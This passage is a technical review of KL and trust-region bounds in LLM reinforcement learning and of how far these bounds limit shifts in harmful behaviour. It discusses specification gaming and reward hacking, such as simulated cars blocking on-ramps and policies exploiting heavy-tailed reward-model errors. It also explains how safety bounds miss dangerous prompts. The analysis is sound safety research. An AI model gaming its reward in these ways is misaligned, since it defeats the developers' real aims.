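In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the performance difference lemma to look for bounds that grow more slowly with length. In the two-lever game, the surrogate went wrong because it used the old policy's chance of reaching the room. Here the "room" is the text written so far, and the surrogate uses the old policy's distribution over texts at every position. The error at each position is at most four times the largest total variation at a single token, multiplied by the total variation between the two policies' distributions over texts up to that point. The first factor does not depend on length, so the power of $T$ depends on how one bounds the second.

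The classical argument adds up total variation token by token. After $t-1$ tokens, the distribution of texts has shifted by at most $(t-1)$ times the per-token maximum. Summing this over all $T$ positions gives roughly $T^2/2$ times that maximum, so the bound grows quadratically with response length.

KL divergence gives a better bound on the shift over long texts. The KL between two distributions over texts equals the sum of the average KLs at each token, so after $t-1$ tokens it is at most $(t-1)D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL. This bound grows like $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$, and summing over positions gives an error of at most $\tfrac{4}{3}T^{3/2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is at most $2/T$.

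The distribution over partial responses cannot shift more than the distribution over complete responses. The KL divergence between the two distributions over complete responses, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\mathrm{seq}}$, therefore bounds the shift at every position. This limits the error to at most $2T\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max} D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\mathrm{seq}}}$, a bound linear in $T$ that Li and colleagues call the mixed bound. The total-variation version is $4T\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max} D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\mathrm{seq}}$.

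They work out an example with 4,096 tokens and a largest per-token KL of 0.0001, which is a hundredth of TRPO's limit.

| Bound | Growth with $T$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Classical, with total variation capped at 1 | $T$, for long responses | 114 |
| KL added over tokens | $T^{3/2}$ | 35 |
| Mixed, in KL | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Mixed, in total variation | $T$ | 4.1 |

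Much of the fall from 1,677 comes from the cap. In the classical sum, the shift in the mix of texts passes 1 after about 142 tokens and keeps growing, although total variation cannot exceed 1.

The last two rows rest on further assumptions. The bound of 8.2 requires a KL of 0.01 over complete responses, but 4,096 tokens at 0.0001 each could add up to 0.41. The mixed bound would then be 52, worse than the bound in the row above it. The bound of 4.1 requires a total variation of 0.005 at any token and 0.05 over the complete response. Li and colleagues have a fourth, "adaptive" bound, which combines the average shift at each position with the worst case for the rest of the response. This bound would be about 5.5 if the same overall KL of 0.01 were spread evenly over the tokens.

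All of these numbers bound the error in an expected reward that cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues call the bound of 1,677 vacuous for that reason, but the bound of 4.1 is vacuous too, because the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to prove an improvement. In the preprint's abstract, they nevertheless claim the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. In the abstract published with ICML, a major machine-learning conference, they make the smaller claim that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds", which is correct for this example.

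A small enough update would make the bounds informative. Suppose the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.01, or one more correct answer in a hundred. A bound then guarantees improvement only if its error term is below 0.01. For a response of 4,096 tokens, the classical bound meets this condition only if the largest per-token KL is below about $6 \times 10^{-10}$, and the $T^{3/2}$ bound only if it is below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

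Li and colleagues trained with a per-token KL threshold of 0.05, which is more than a million times larger. At that threshold and 4,096 tokens, the $T^{3/2}$ bound allows an error of about 2,600 when every total variation is capped at 1.

### A limit on change from the same numbers

The last row of the table assumes that the distribution over complete responses has shifted by 0.05 in total variation. Since the reward of a response lies between 0 and 1, this shift can change expected reward by at most 0.05 in either direction. The improvement bound has an error of 4.1 for the same shift, so it is much weaker than the limit that follows from the assumption alone.

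The two results differ so much because they limit different quantities. An improvement bound limits the surrogate's error, and the surrogate is a sum of thousands of terms that can all be wrong in the same direction. A shift bound directly limits the distance between the two distributions over responses, which doesn't depend on the surrogate and can't exceed a fixed maximum.

This also shows that the tiny steps in the previous calculation could achieve little. If every token's KL is below $3 \times 10^{-8}$, the KL over 4,096 tokens is at most about 0.00012, and expected reward can change by less than 0.008. A surrogate gain of 0.01 would then overstate the true gain, although the theorem could still guarantee that the true gain was positive. With the classical bound's per-token limit of $6 \times 10^{-10}$, expected reward could change by at most about 0.001.

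A shift bound is useful only if the total shift is small, and a per-token threshold may not keep it small. At 0.05 nats per token, the KL over 4,096 tokens could reach 205 nats, which is too large for the bound to rule out any change. But the KL over complete responses is an average over the rollout policy's output, so software can estimate it from the responses it already has. The improvement bounds depend on the largest KL over all contexts, which cannot be estimated this way.

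### A condition that samples can refute

Li and colleagues built a training method, trust region masking, around their bounds. After the rollout policy generates a batch, the method computes the exact KL at each token over the whole vocabulary. If the KL at any token in a response exceeds the threshold, the method drops the entire response from the gradient.

PPO acts on single tokens, which is too local for a guarantee about whole responses. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that masking one token leaves the contexts of the remaining tokens unchanged. If the tenth token of a response is unlikely under the new policy, masking it still leaves the later tokens training the model on a text that the new policy might hardly ever write. *FlashREINFORCE* accepts or rejects whole responses instead. The bound it relies on, from November 2026, still grows with the square of the drift summed over the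 response.

The masking theorem has three parts. The first is that every accepted response stays within the threshold at each of its tokens, and the second is that the threshold does not depend on length. Both follow directly from how the mask is defined. The third part limits the surrogate's error to the smallest of the bounds above, but only if the KL is within the threshold in every context the model could reach, including those that no sampled response contains. A batch of 512 responses with 4,096 tokens each covers about two million contexts, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single reply has ten billion possible two-token openings.

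Li and colleagues describe a violation with an ordinary cause, which can happen in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a rounding difference between the generating software and the training software can change which ones handle a token. The probability of that token might then be 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other, even with the same weights. The KL in that context would be nearly 6 nats.

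Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking can reveal when the theorem's condition has failed but cannot make the theorem hold. The mask never rejects anything if the condition holds everywhere, so any rejection means that the condition is false and the error bound no longer applies. They also see a practical benefit in removing responses with extreme ratios, which would otherwise dominate the gradient.

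They also warn against relying on a high acceptance rate. The rejected responses tend to be those with the largest ratios, which contribute the most to the surrogate. Removing them can change the surrogate by an amount proportional to $T$, even as the share of rejected responses approaches zero.

Their practical advice is harder to reconcile with this argument. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70% as a check on the condition, but one rejected response is enough to show that the condition fails, and at 70% acceptance, about 150 responses in a batch of 512 are rejected. Even if all 512 responses pass, the condition may not hold, because the usual 95% confidence limit still allows about 0.6% of the rollout policy's responses to violate the threshold.

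To do without the condition, Li and colleagues split the responses into an accepted and a rejected group and charge for the rejected ones explicitly. If $q$ is the share of the rollout policy's responses that the mask rejects, their result is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; S_{\text{masked}} - B_{\text{accepted}} - q - D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\mathrm{seq}}$$

where $B_{\text{accepted}}$ limits the surrogate's error on accepted responses. Software can observe $q$ directly, which is a real advantage over a maximum across all contexts.

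As it stands, this inequality cannot prove an improvement. Its first two terms together never exceed the true gain on accepted responses, which is at most $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\mathrm{seq}}$, the amount by which the whole distribution has shifted. Subtracting both $q$ and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\mathrm{seq}}$ therefore leaves at most $-q$. The $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\mathrm{seq}}$ term is unnecessary, because even losing all the reward on rejected responses lowers the expected reward by at most $q$. Without that term, the inequality can prove an improvement, but only if $q$ is smaller than $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\mathrm{seq}}$. In the example with a shift of 0.05, the mask would have to reject fewer than 5% of responses, whereas the practical advice tolerates 30%.

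The error on accepted responses is also a problem. One way to bound it without assuming anything about unseen contexts is to accept only responses in which every log ratio is within $\tau$ of zero. The bound then contains the factor $e^{(T-t)\tau} - 1$, which is about 59 at the start of a 4,096-token response even when $\tau$ is 0.001.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

The bounds so far apply one threshold to the whole response, although the identity for $\Delta$ shows that position matters. A change at one token can alter the context of every later token, which in an 8,192-token response means 8,191 tokens for a change at the first position and none for a change at the last. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for position in both the theorem and the training rule.

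Their rule limits total variation in two ways. First, each token gets a weight that falls linearly from 1 at the start of the response to 0.8 at the end, and the token's weighted total variation must stay below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the first token may shift by 0.15 and the last by about 0.19. Second, the weighted average over all tokens so far must stay below a much lower limit, such as 0.015, so large shifts early in a response leave less room for later ones.

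The proof uses this second limit. In the quadratic bound, the shift at each token is multiplied by the number of tokens still to come, and the worst case is a shift at the full threshold everywhere. The running average rules that case out. The early tokens, which have the largest multipliers, can reach only 0.015 on average, so one of the two factors of the threshold in the penalty becomes the lower limit:

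$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; S - 2T(T-1)\,\frac{0.15 \times 0.015}{0.8}$$

A single limit on the average over the finished response would be looser by a factor of just under two, because large shifts at the beginning could then be offset by smaller ones later.

With these settings, which Mao and colleagues used for a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters, the penalty is one-eighth of what it is with a uniform threshold of 0.15. For a response of 8,192 tokens, it falls from about 3 million to about 377,000. An appendix gives an alternative penalty that caps total variation at 1 and grows only linearly with response length. With equal weights and the same two limits, this penalty would be about 490. The rule also performed well in their training runs, but the bound can't explain that result, because the reward is at most 1 and even a penalty of 490 far exceeds it.

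The theorem requires every response to stay within the limits, but the software again enforces less than that. Like PPO's clipping, it only blocks updates that would push a token further outside the limits.

The part of the theory that still holds gives a reason to allocate a fixed allowance in one way rather than another. This can be useful to someone designing a training rule, but it does not mean that staying within the allowance guarantees improvement.

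### The whole response as one action

Every penalty in this section comes from treating a response as a sequence of separate choices. Treating the complete response as a single action instead sets $T = 1$, which makes the penalty in the quadratic bound exactly zero. This is because the policy then acts only once, after reading the prompt, and changing the policy does not change the distribution of prompts.

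The importance weight is then the full product of token ratios, $W = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T$, and the reweighting is exact. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) points out that this removes the mismatch that TRPO has to bound. Its appendix also notes a weakness of token-level ratios when all tokens share one advantage. If a good and a bad response begin with the same words, those words have the same ratios in both, so the ratios cannot reflect which continuation the new policy now prefers.

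The problem is now variance rather than bias, so Zheng and colleagues use the surrogate instead. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of $W$ grows exponentially with the number of tokens.

*PipelineRL* (2025) monitors training with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as a set of unequally weighted ones, as a share of the set's size. If the KL is 0.0001 in every context and the changes are small and even, the average of $W^2$ for 4,096-token responses is about 2.3, so the effective sample size is 44%. With 512 independent responses, the standard error of an estimate of the new policy's expected reward would then be no more than about 0.07. The $T^{3/2}$ bound allows an error of 35 at the same per-token KL.

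At a KL of 0.001, however, the average of $W^2$ is about 3,600, so the 512 responses provide less information than a single fresh one, and the estimate is useless. The exact method goes from workable to unusable within a factor of ten in KL. A practical algorithm has to reduce the variance of the weights, and each way of doing so gives up some of the exactness.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states a TRPO-style guarantee for whole responses. The constant in front of the KL depends only on the range of rewards, but the bound still depends on response length, because the KL is between distributions over complete responses and is therefore a sum over all the tokens. The penalty is also unnecessary in this setting, since the surrogate with the full product $W$ is exact.

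Their algorithm replaces $W$ with the geometric mean of the token ratios, $W^{1/T}$, which keeps the numbers manageable. In one set of runs, the clipping limits were 0.003 to 0.005 away from 1. A geometric mean of 1.003 corresponds to a full ratio of about 2.5 for a response of 300 tokens and about 8,000 for one of 3,000. *VESPO* identifies this as a bias that depends on length: two responses can receive the same weight even if the new policy has raised the probability of one by a small factor and the other by a factor of thousands.

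## Bounds on how far a model's behaviour can shift

To apply a shift bound to harm, let $h_0$ be the probability that the reference policy gives a harmful response to a prompt, under any definition of harm, and let $h$ be the same probability after training.

### From token divergences to a harm rate

The derivation has three steps. The first is the rule behind the $T^{3/2}$ bound, that the KL over complete responses is the sum of the average KLs at each token:

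$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_t)\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_t)$ is the divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities after the text $s_t$. The averages run over texts that the trained policy writes. An average of 0.00002 nats at each of 1,000 tokens makes 0.02 nats for the whole response.

The second step sorts all possible responses into two piles, harmful and harmless. *ThinkSafe* (2026) splits the KL in this way into a part between the piles and a part within each:

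$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{kl}(h, h_0) + h\,D_{\text{harmful}} + (1-h)\,D_{\text{harmless}}$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(h,h_0) = h\ln\frac{h}{h_0} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}$$

$D_{\text{harmful}}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over responses, given that the response is harmful, and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ is the same quantity for harmless responses. Neither can be negative, so dropping them gives $\mathrm{kl}(h,h_0) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which sorting outcomes into coarser groups never increases a divergence.

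The last step is Pinsker's inequality. As a function of $h$, the two-outcome KL and its slope are both zero at $h = h_0$. Its second derivative is $1/(h(1-h))$, which is never below 4. Integrating twice gives $\mathrm{kl}(h,h_0) \ge 2(h-h_0)^2$, and therefore

$$|h - h_0| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

A KL of 0.02 nats over complete responses limits the change in the harm rate to ten percentage points.

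*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) derives the same bound for language models and extends it from one prompt to many. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the bound also holds for the average harm rate and the average KL over the same prompts. The paper states its result with $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is twice as large, and gives tidiness as the only reason. Its main theorem also adds the miss rate of the safety classifier that guides training, but this term is unnecessary because a lemma in the proof already bounds the harm rate without it.

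### A one-in-a-million behaviour

A limit of ten percentage points is informative when the reference policy misbehaves 30% of the time, but nearly useless for rare behaviours. If $h_0$ is one in a million, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats gives a Pinsker limit of about 0.07, which is 70,000 times the original rate. Li and colleagues note that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergence is concentrated on a few outcomes, and a rare harm is such a case.

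Stopping after the second step and solving $\mathrm{kl}(h,h_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for $h$ numerically gives a tighter bound. A KL of 0.01 nats then allows a harm rate of about 0.0016, which is still a 1,600-fold rise. With 10 nats the rate can reach 0.76, and with about 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, it can reach 1.

These figures are the tightest that KL alone can give, because a policy exists that attains them. That policy multiplies the probability of every harmful response by 1,600 and makes every harmless response about 0.16% less likely. Its KL is small because harmless responses make up almost all of the model's output, and their probabilities barely change.

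The bound also depends on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. The figures above are for the order used in the usual RLHF penalty, with the trained policy first. With the reference policy first, 0.01 nats allows a rate of about 0.01, six times higher.

Two other measures use the ratio $W$ of the trained policy's probability for a complete response to the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $(W-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses. It limits the change in the harm rate to $\sqrt{\chi^2 h_0(1-h_0)}$, which shrinks as the harm gets rarer. A maximum-ratio limit caps $W$ at some number $C$ for every response, so $h \le C h_0$.

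| Limit on the trained policy | Highest harm rate allowed, starting from 1 in a million | Limit needed to keep the rate at 10 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | about 10,000 in a million | 0.000009 |
| KL of 0.01 nats | about 1,600 in a million | 0.000014 nats |
| Chi-squared of 0.01 | about 100 in a million | 0.00008 |
| Maximum ratio of 10 | 10 in a million | 10 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since 0.01 does not mean the same thing in each row. A limit on total variation or KL that is tight enough to keep a one-in-a-million harm below ten in a million would prevent almost all learning. A maximum ratio of 10 gives the same guarantee but allows a total variation of up to 0.9, because the policy can stop producing outputs that made up nine-tenths of the reference policy's probability.

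A limit on the probability ratio is weak for behaviours that are not rare. If the reference policy refuses a borderline request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, a maximum ratio of 10 allows the fine-tuned model to comply every time. A KL limit of 0.01 nats would be much stricter in this case, keeping compliance below about 17% by Pinsker's inequality.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which respects a maximum-ratio limit by design. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action.

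If the quantilizer picks from the top share $q$, it takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. So for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody thought to measure, its expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, or ten times when $q = 0.1$. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that satisfies this guarantee for every such cost achieves a higher expected utility.

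Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from a language model's reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. If $n$ is 10, a given response can be selected only if it is among the ten drawn, so its probability is at most ten times its probability under the reference policy.

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from its base distribution. In general, a policy with that KL divergence could raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to as much as one in five. But this quantilizer makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the harm's probability is at most ten in a million.

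MIRI points out that the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When an agent makes a series of choices, the ratios multiply, so six choices with a limit of 10 each have a joint limit of a million. A response is a long series of such choices, one per token. Even if PPO kept every token's ratio below 1.2, which it does not, the ratio for a whole response could pass a million after 76 tokens. A per-token limit would have to be about 1.0006 to keep the joint ratio for 4,096 tokens within 10.

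Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where the unmeasured part of the reward can be beneficial as well as harmful. In the base distribution, rare hidden benefits may offset frequent hidden harms. A quantilizer that keeps only a tenth of the actions may keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey proved that if there is a limit to how bad the hidden part can be but not to how good, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

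Carey also tried quantilizers on three modified games, in which the score given to the agent differed from the true objective. In all three, the quantilizers beat agents trained purely on the score, but in two they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game that satisfied the theorem's condition. One likely reason is that the software trained a network to imitate the best demonstrations instead of sampling from the top share directly, and such a network may give some actions more than their allowed probability. A language model whose weights have been trained towards a quantilizer would have the same problem.

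### Many small updates

All the limits so far restrict the distance from the reference policy. A trust region moves with the rollout policy, so bounding the total drift requires adding up the bounds for each update.

KL divergences do not simply add up from one policy to the next, but total variations do, in the sense that the total is never more than the sum. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes a memory-based learning architecture, states the resulting theorem. If update $i$ has a KL of at most $\kappa_i$, then after $K$ updates

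$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_K, \pi_0) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_i}{2}}$$

If each of 1,000 updates shifts the model by 0.0001 nats, measured over complete responses, each adds about 0.007 to the bound on total variation, and the sum is about 7. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous from the 142nd update onward. Guaranteeing a total shift of at most 0.05 would require keeping each of the 1,000 updates within five billionths of a nat.

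The sum overstates the possible shift only slightly. Suppose every update uses its full 0.0001 nats to make one behaviour more common, starting from a rate of one in a million. The first update can raise the rate to about 38 in a million, and the tenth can bring it to roughly one in 225. After about 110 updates the behaviour occurs half the time, and after about 220 it is practically certain.

The actual drift depends on the direction of the steps. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives a simple example with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. If each update moves the centre of the distribution by the same amount in the same direction, the KL from the start after $K$ updates is $K^2$ times the KL of one update. For 1,000 updates of 0.0001 nats, the total is 100 nats. If the directions were random and independent, the squared distances would add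 up instead, and the total would average about 0.1 nats. In reinforcement learning, all updates follow the same reward, so their directions are not random and independent, but no real run moves in a perfectly straight line either.

When the reference policy is replaced from time to time, as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run with its 26 successive references, the bounds still have to be summed, but there are fewer terms. For the sum to rule out even the largest possible shift in behaviour, the KL over complete responses would have to stay below about 0.003 nats between replacements.

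Limits on how much each update can raise a response's probability multiply across updates. If each update can make a response at most 1.01 times as likely as before, 1,000 updates could make it about 21,000 times as likely.

Anyone who keeps the original weights can measure the divergence between the first and last policies directly, without summing the per-step bounds. The sum is a poor substitute for that measurement, so a small trust region by itself gives no useful bound on the total shift over a long training run.

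### Which prompts the bound covers

The bound applies only to the prompts on which the divergence is measured. For example, a KL divergence measured on mathematics questions limits how much the answers to those questions have changed, but not how much the answers to other prompts have changed, even though the same weights produce both.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, describe a case where even the requests can be the same. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to be safer. During training, they used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message), which they called a guardrail, to tell the model to assess each request and refuse harmful ones. They removed the guardrail for testing because people who download an open model may not use one. One of their comparison runs used GRPO with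 a KL penalty to the starting model, and the software computed that penalty with the guardrail in place. As they point out, a small KL under the guardrail does not bound the change in the unsafe rate in plain chat, without the guardrail. Bounding that change would require a KL measured in plain chat.

A model can change a lot while the KL penalty barely increases. For a small change $u$ in the weights, the KL on the training prompts is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}u^{\top}Fu$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the model's outputs on those prompts. The weights can move far along a direction that hardly affects these outputs with almost no increase in KL, but the same movement may still change the answers to other prompts.

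The bound would have been weak in this run even with the KL penalty on. The logged KL term stayed below about 0.0019 per token, but responses averaged up to about 790 tokens, so the total could reach 1.5 nats. At that level, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a behaviour to change by as much as 87 percentage points. The logged figure was also only a diagnostic, because the software sampled tokens from a sharpened and truncated version of the distribution it used to compute the KL. The measured unsafe rate in plain chat barely changed, but the penalty does not guarantee this.

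The divergence can instead be measured on the prompts one cares about. *TMS* (2026) does this in its theorem on forgetting, which bounds the change in a model's score on held-out tasks in terms of the KL divergence on those tasks' prompts. Measuring KL is practical because it requires only the two models' probabilities for sampled responses, not a judgement of whether each response was harmful. The result still covers only the prompts on which KL was measured. *ThinkSafe*, which fine-tunes models on safety data they generated themselves, likewise notes that its analysis does not show that behaviour preserved on one prompt distribution carries over to another.

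The average divergence over a broad set of prompts can also be small when the model has changed a lot on dangerous ones, just as TRPO's average KL can be small despite a large change in a rare state. A divergence of 10 nats confined to dangerous requests would allow the one-in-a-million harm to occur up to 76% of the time on those requests. The bound on the average harm rate would still be correct because such requests are rare, but an attacker may send one every time.

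### A theorem about safety after mathematics training

A theorem in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which training on tasks with checkable answers leaves safety exactly unchanged. The training objective is the success rate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

They assume that each response follows one of a finite number of "token paths", which are something like styles of solution. Given the prompt $x$, a path $r$ has a fixed probability of success, $g(r)$, and a fixed probability of being safe, $s(r)$. The policy that maximises the objective then reweights the reference policy's paths:

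$$p^*(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing $w(r)$ for $e^{g(r)/\beta}$, the change in the safety rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

The right-hand side equals the size of the change, although Cho and colleagues present it as an upper bound. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. If they are not independent, the paper gives a fallback bound of $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ on the change, which needs only the first assumption.

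Everything here depends on $\beta$, and for their model with 7 billion parameters Cho and colleagues set it to 0.0001. At that value, a path that succeeds 51% of the time gains a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, over one that succeeds 50% of the time. Imagine that the reference policy splits its responses evenly between a careful path that succeeds 50% of the time and is always safe, and a shortcut that succeeds 51% of the time and is safe 80% of the time. The reference policy is safe 90% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the shortcut, so it is safe 80% of the time. Success and safety are close to unrelated in any practical sense, but the theorem requires exact independence, and with so small a $\beta$ the optimum exploits any difference at all. (Their model with 32 billion parameters had a $\beta$ of 0.001, at which the same one-point difference is still worth a factor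 of about 22,000.)

The fallback does not help much. Suppose that each path is a single response, which either succeeds or fails. The optimum is then almost exactly the reference policy with its failures removed. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $P$, every successful response becomes $1/P$ times as likely, and

$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{P} - 1$$

The bound is below 1 only if the reference policy's success rate, $P$, is more than one half. When $P$ is 80%, the bound still allows safety to change by 50 percentage points. It guarantees a change of less than one percentage point only if $P$ is more than 99.99%, and there would be little reason to train on questions where the policy already succeeds that often.

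The KL penalty itself hardly restrains this optimum. When $P$ is one half, removing the failures produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, which reduces the objective by 0.00007, while the reward increases by 0.5.

Bounding the maximum probability ratio gives a much tighter limit for the same policy. The reference policy with its failures removed is a quantilizer that keeps the top share $P$, so no response is more than $1/P$ times as likely as before. At $P = 0.5$, a harm with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most two in a million, whereas the chi-squared bound, as Cho and colleagues state it, rules out nothing. This seems to be the strongest argument for the safety of this kind of training. It doesn't require independence, but it does require training to reach the optimum. Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early, and a policy that hasn't reached the optimum may exceed the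 ratio limit because it was trained with shared weights and noisy gradients.

The objective also averages only over mathematics questions, so responses to other requests do not affect it and are all equally optimal. Nearly every response to the mathematics questions is safe, so the theorem's guarantee adds little there. Cho and colleagues measured safety on hateful and dangerous requests and found almost no deterioration. Their theorem cannot explain this result, because the formula for the optimal policy does not apply to those requests.

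## Proven limits of divergence penalties as a safeguard

An improvement guarantee covers only the reward used in training, so if that reward is flawed, a policy can satisfy the guarantee while getting worse at the real aim. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator, in which a few autonomous cars earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles, although the real aim was short commutes. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Every update towards this behaviour could have satisfied an improvement theorem, yet the penalty for commute time ended up about 25 times as large as under a model of ordinary human driving.

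### Heavy-tailed errors

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the reference policy, where developers hope the reward is accurate enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this safeguard can fail at any KL divergence above zero. They write the trained reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. The result depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-\lambda t}$ for every positive $\lambda$.

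If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To build one, choose a threshold $t$ and a number $c$. Raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keep their proportions, and scale everything else down. These responses now contribute at least $t \times c/t = c$ to the average reward, and the KL is about

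$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks like $1/t^3$. With $c = 10$ and an initial average reward of 0, the construction gives the following figures.

| Threshold | Share of responses above it, before and after | New average reward | KL | Highest average at this KL if rewards were normal |
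|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 900 million, then 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 nats | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in $10^{18}$, then 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 0.024 |

In the second row, the extreme responses have become nine trillion times as likely. Their contribution to the KL is only the logarithm of that factor, about 30, multiplied by their share of responses, one in 100,000. If that share falls a little more slowly, as $t^{-0.8}$, the average reward goes to infinity while the KL still goes to zero.

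Light tails prevent this. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and cancels the $1/t$ factor in front, so the KL settles near $c$. With a normal distribution, the KL grows without limit.

The true utility $V$ hardly changes in these examples. If $V$ lies between 0 and 1, changing one response in 100,000 changes its average by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. The name is a little strong when the KL is vanishing, because the shift bounds still apply and the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy. However, a high reward at a small KL does not imply a better model. At a larger fixed KL, Kwa and colleagues think optimisation would probably lower quality to make the rare hacks more extreme, but they argue for this with a toy model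 and don't prove it.

They also show that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true utility without bound. This result depends mainly on independence. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. Training on the flawed reward therefore produces the same true utility as training on the true reward with the same $\beta$.

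Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of utility, and they give a light-tailed example where dependence ruins the result. Let $V$ be standard normal. Let the error have a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and let it be zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, yet selecting for ever higher $U$ raises the average utility only to about 1, although $V$ has no upper limit. The highest totals come almost entirely from responses with $V$ below 1 and very large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection favours the responses with $V$ close to 1, which need a slightly smaller error to reach the same total.)

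El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the independence assumption. Suppose utility and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $k$. Selecting for rewards above a high threshold $m$ gives an average utility of about

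$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+2k}\,m$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for the case where utility has the larger variance, and in that case utility keeps rising. But with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $k = -1.5$, the same formula gives $-0.25m$, so utility falls even though both tails are light. They also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where utility is small. Optimisation then drives utility to its minimum, faster when the error's tail is lighter.

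### The tails of actual reward models

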